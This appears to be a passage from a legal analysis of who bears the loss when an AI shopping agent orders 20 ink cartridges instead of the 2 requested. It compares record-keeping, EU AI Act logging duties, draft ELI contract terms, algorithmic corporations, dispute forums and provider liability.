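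It would make more sense to put pressure on the company that designs the approval screen than to be strict with the user. There is an argument for strictness, because if users knew that courts would hold them to their mandates for all purposes, they would write narrower ones, and fewer bad orders would get through. But providers usually design the screen and suggest the limits. Broad limits suit them, since customers face fewer interruptions, and under a strict rule those limits would also protect providers from claims.

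Defenders of signed records can also reply that unsigned records are worse. If the provider keeps an unsigned log, an employee could change the consumer's "2" to "20" after she complains, and she might never be able to prove it. This is a good argument, but a company that holds its own signing key can also alter a log and sign it again. The protection comes from giving someone else a signed copy, or a hash of one, when the record is made. If the provider had sent the consumer a signed copy of her instruction on the day she typed it, she could now prove that she asked for 2.

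The reply is convincing when the choice is between signed and unsigned versions of the same record, but the two records in the ink purchase are about different things. The signed mandate is evidence that she allowed purchases of up to $1,000, and the unsigned chat is evidence that she asked for 2 cartridges. Both can be accurate. A judge should ask whether she edited her screenshot of the chat, and can check it against the provider's copy, her earlier orders and how quickly she complained. But a judge who relies only on the mandate because it is signed disregards the only direct evidence of what she told her agent to buy.

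## What would make a signed record lead to someone who must answer?

The consumer's best evidence that she asked for 2 cartridges is a chat that her provider may delete. Even if the chat survives, she needs someone who must answer her claim, and a way to recover the $720 without spending more than that. Some proposals would improve the records. Others would settle attribution by contract, put agents inside a legal entity, create new forums for disputes or make providers pay.

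### Keeping more than the mandate

Goodwin advises providers and merchants to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. The firm considers a voice prompt or a ticked box insufficient. It also recommends stating how much discretion the agent has over anything the user did not specify. In the ink purchase, four records would be particularly useful.

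| Record | Use in a dispute over the 20 cartridges |
|---|---|
| The instruction as she typed it | Distinguishes the agent's misreading (a) from her typing error (d) |
| Tool outputs, meaning the web pages and other data the agent received | Can reveal planted text (b) |
| The model and version that handled each step | Helps to show whether the provider kept using a version it knew to be faulty |
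| The confirmation screen, with her response | Shows whether she saw the number 20 before the agent ordered |

A confirmation step can also prevent the order. If the consumer's wallet asked her to approve any payment above $200, she would probably notice the 20 in variants (a), (b) and (d). The request would also alert her to the thief in (c). The wallet must enforce the rule, though, because a thief with his own program can ignore a rule that exists only in her agent. But people who get too many requests stop reading them, and a careless tap would give the seller and the provider proof that she approved 20.

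### Logging under the EU AI Act

EU law will require logs from some AI systems, though not from an ordinary shopping agent. *Article 12* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally) monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

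Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes a matching duty for deployers under article 26(6).

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

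According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the stand-alone category covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It includes systems that assess creditworthiness but not an agent that buys printer ink. The consumer would have no deployer duties anyway, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

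*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough even for high-risk systems, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For the ink purchase, such logs would be enough, because they would show a 2 in the input and a 20 in the output. The criticism matters more in a company where one employee sets the limit, another gives the instruction and a third is supposed to review the order.

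A provider that deletes its logs after six months keeps them long enough for a return or a typical card dispute, but American sellers of goods generally have four years to sue and English sellers have six years. By the time a case reaches court, the signed mandate and order may be the only records left.

Keeping everything for six years would burden millions of users who never have a dispute. A year of shopping instructions can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or money trouble, and tool outputs may include other people's emails. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do* notes that logs of AI decisions about individuals are likely to be personal data, so EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep them. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could give the consumer a signed copy of each instruction, which she can keep as long as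 she likes, and delete its own copy after the periods for returns and card disputes end.

### Agreeing on attribution in advance

Two businesses that trade regularly can decide by contract what happens when an agent goes wrong. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer terms for this that companies could put into a framework agreement or a platform's rules. They are working with UNCITRAL on behalf of the European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules. The draft is dated 28 May 2026, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it.

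Under the basic term, the party that uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what the system does. The parties can add an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three alternative ways. Suppose a company's agreement with an ink supplier allows the company's agent to order up to $1,000 at a time. An employee asks for 2 cartridges, and the agent orders 20 for $800.

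- Under definition A, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The order is within the $1,000 limit, so the company is bound.
- Under definition B, the test is what the parties could reasonably expect from this kind of system, given its permitted purposes. The company is probably bound, because an $800 order for ink is unremarkable.
- Under definition C, an outcome is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract. If the employee's instruction counts as an objective, the company has a defence.

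The consequences of an unexpected outcome also vary. One option releases the company automatically. Another binds the company unless it gives prompt notice. A third lets the company accept or reject the order if it decides promptly. If ink fell from $40 to $30 a cartridge the next day, a company with that choice could reject the order and save $200 by buying 20 cartridges elsewhere. The weakest option entitles the company to object and ask for a joint review, but releases it only if the supplier agrees.

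Definition C comes closest to what the buyer wanted, but it puts the loss on a supplier that could not see the employee's instruction. Unlike article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, the draft's exception doesn't depend on what the supplier could have known, so suppliers may refuse it or charge more to accept it.

It also makes proof difficult, because the company or its provider holds the evidence of what the employee asked for. The draft does not require either party to keep or share logs. Companies that choose definition C should add a term that does, or the supplier will have to rely on the buyer's account of the instruction.

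The terms on "eligible" systems let the parties list the systems each of them can use. Under one option, a company that uses an unlisted system is bound by what that system does, must compensate the other side for losses, and can lose the exception for unexpected outcomes. If the list names a particular model version and the provider replaces it, the company could lose that exception without knowing the version had changed.

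Consumers cannot use these terms as they stand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner limit the first phase to business contracts and note that a consumer version would have to take account of the law on unfair terms.

### Giving the agent's key to a company

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The seller could therefore claim its $800 from the entity, even though the software itself remains no more a legal person than before. The design connects an order with a human as follows:

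1. A public register records the A-corp, its unique number and its human owners.
2. An AI manager receives a master private key that can bind the A-corp.
3. The manager issues tokens to other agents, each with limits on time, amount or type of action.
4. The buying agent presents its token with the order, and the seller checks the signature and the limits.
5. If a dispute follows, an investigator traces the token to the master key, the key to the A-corp, and the A-corp to its owners.

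This would help most when several models from different companies work on one task, because nobody would have to decide which of them counts as "the agent". The A-corp could not escape a contract by arguing that a subordinate system exceeded its authority, since the subordinate would have no separate legal existence.

But a token shows only what the AI manager allowed. If the manager misunderstood the consumer and issued a token for 20 cartridges when she had asked for 2, the trail would lead to her without showing the mistake. In variant (c), the scheme might even leave her worse off. Arbel and colleagues would assign responsibility "based on key possession and delegation", so an order that a thief's AI agent placed with a stolen token could bind her A-corp. Today she would normally owe nothing for such an order.

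Her loss would at least be limited, because the owners of an A-corp, like shareholders, would usually risk only what they had put into it. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and partly because liability doesn't deter owners who could not have prevented the harm. They would remove the limit if experience showed that owners should pay more.

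Suppose she puts $100 into the A-corp. If a shop takes payment before shipping, the $800 payment fails and nobody loses anything. A supplier that gives 30 days' credit may recover only $100 and whatever cartridges remain. Suppliers can check the A-corp's funds before dealing with it, but a stranger who never chose to deal with it has no such chance. If the A-corp damaged a stranger's computer network and caused a $50,000 loss, the record would identify the owner, but the victim might still recover only $100.

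Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they give the entity too little capital, mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively, but American courts have often been reluctant to do so. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the corporation's lack of money was not enough to make him personally liable. An A-corp would therefore need minimum capital or compulsory insurance in proportion to the harm its agents could do.

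### Courts, arbitrators and automated tribunals

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and David Hoffman, a law professor, argue in an April 2026 paper that agentic commerce needs new legal infrastructure. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they don't expect normal market development to supply it. They predict that without it, courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for humans, and that the results will be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which published the paper and earns fees from resolving disputes privately, so she has a professional interest in the conclusion.

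The argument is strongest on evidence and cost. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which introduces an interview with both, lists the difficulty of proving what an agent agreed to and errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions. It also mentions irreversible payments, such as those made in stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), where a buyer has no card issuer to ask for a refund. The argument is weaker on unpredictability because, although courts may disagree about whether software can have authority, the main theories all lead to the same result against the seller in variant (a).

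McCormack and David Fisher, who runs the legal technology company Integra Ledger, have also proposed what such infrastructure should contain. Their paper, *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026), describes four layers: an identifiable human, a verified organisation, a permanent record of the agreement and its governing law, and limited authority for the agent. They argue that a fraudster would have to defeat all four at once. But variant (a) involves no fraudster. The consumer and the seller are both identifiable, a record shows the terms, and the agent stays within its $1,000 limit. The layers would give the consumer someone to sue and a forum to sue in, but they would not reveal the mistake.

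Fisher and McCormack recommend recording the agreement on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They claim that no other technology can provide a permanent and independently verifiable record. For a purchase of ink, signed copies held by both sides and an independent time stamp would probably work just as well.

The AAA has since launched its own standard. AAA-ICDR's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how agents can find the terms of a transaction beforehand and prove them afterwards. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the contributors. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* counted more than twenty protocols for agent commerce by March 2026 and found that none dealt with what happens when a transaction goes wrong.

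Rivals have appeared quickly, which casts some doubt on the claim that the market won't produce dispute systems. In July, 27 companies launched Internet Court, which combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Escrow could help the consumer, because a third party would hold her $800 while she objected.

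*ADRP* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, separates disputes about cryptography from disputes about meaning. Agents could flag a problem, but only the people or companies they act for could file a claim. In variant (a), the dispute over the 20 cartridges is about meaning. The stolen key case fits neither category well, since the signature is valid and everyone agrees on what the order says. The draft also treats silence as approval after a time limit, which would be hard on a consumer who is away when the parcel arrives.

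Private dispute systems can also prevent people from claiming together. If the same faulty update caused 5,000 customers to lose $720 each on 18 unwanted cartridges, their losses would total $3.6 million. A class action could recover that sum, but few people would pay a filing fee and argue alone over $720. An arbitration clause that bars class actions would therefore protect the provider most when its software failed most widely. In the UK, such a clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. American consumers have no general protection of this kind.

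### Making the provider pay

The provider is better placed than the consumer to prevent a misreading because it can see errors across all its customers. The law could therefore leave the $800 contract in place, so that the seller gets paid, and require the provider to reimburse the consumer.

EU law already provides part of this. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, and the provider of a continuing service has to prove that it did. This reversal of the burden of proof could help her even if the logs are missing, though the provider may argue that occasional mistakes are normal. The directive itself only entitles her to have the service corrected, pay a lower price or end the subscription. National law determines whether she can recover the $720.

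The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It imposes liability without proof of carelessness, but only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover money spent on unwanted ink. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

No statute or bill of 2026 appears to make providers pay for orders that exceed a shopper's instructions. A legislature could start from ELI's 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain that these rules also cover the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant. Or the legislature could copy the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for fraud. The provider would then bear most of the loss in variants (a) and (b), and in (c) if the key leaked from its servers.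 Such a statute would have to measure the agent's conduct against the shopper's instruction, not the mandate.

The strongest objection is cost, including claims from customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent. If one order in 1,000 went wrong and each error cost the provider $720, a charge of 72 cents per order would cover the losses. If customers returned the goods and the remaining loss was $60 per error, 6 cents would be enough. But software errors may not be independent. A bad update that spoiled 100,000 orders overnight would cost $6 million even at $60 each, and could bankrupt a small provider.

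Insurance could spread that risk, though existing policies may not fit. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for AI tools that perform below expectations. That cover might not apply if an agent misreads one order but otherwise performs as expected. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

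A provider can also promise refunds in its own terms without waiting for a statute. It would then have a reason to ask for confirmation of unusual orders and keep a record of the instruction, because both would reduce the refunds it owed.

### Twenty cartridges under each proposal

The table assumes that she has the $1,000 mandate and that the seller could not see her instruction. For the ELI terms, it assumes that the buyer is a company and that the contract uses definition C with the option requiring prompt notice.

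| Proposal | Failure it would repair | Main cost | Result for the 20 cartridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller records | Nobody can prove the instruction | Less privacy | She still owes the seller, but has a stronger claim against the provider in (a) and (b) |
| Confirmation above $200, enforced by the wallet | A broad limit lets a wrong order through | Interruptions | Probably no purchase in any variant |
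| ELI draft terms | The contract ignores the buyer's actual instruction | Sellers bear errors they cannot see | The company can escape in (a) and probably in (b), but not in (d) |
| A-corp | No legal person stands behind the agents' key | Registration, capital and unpaid creditors | The entity owes $800 in (a), (b) and (d), and possibly in (c) |
| New dispute forum | The claim costs more than it is worth | Fees and perhaps the loss of class actions | The same debts, unless the forum adopts its own rules |
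| Provider liability | The company that could prevent the error doesn't pay | Higher charges for users | The seller keeps its $800, and the provider reimburses most of her loss in (a) and (b) |
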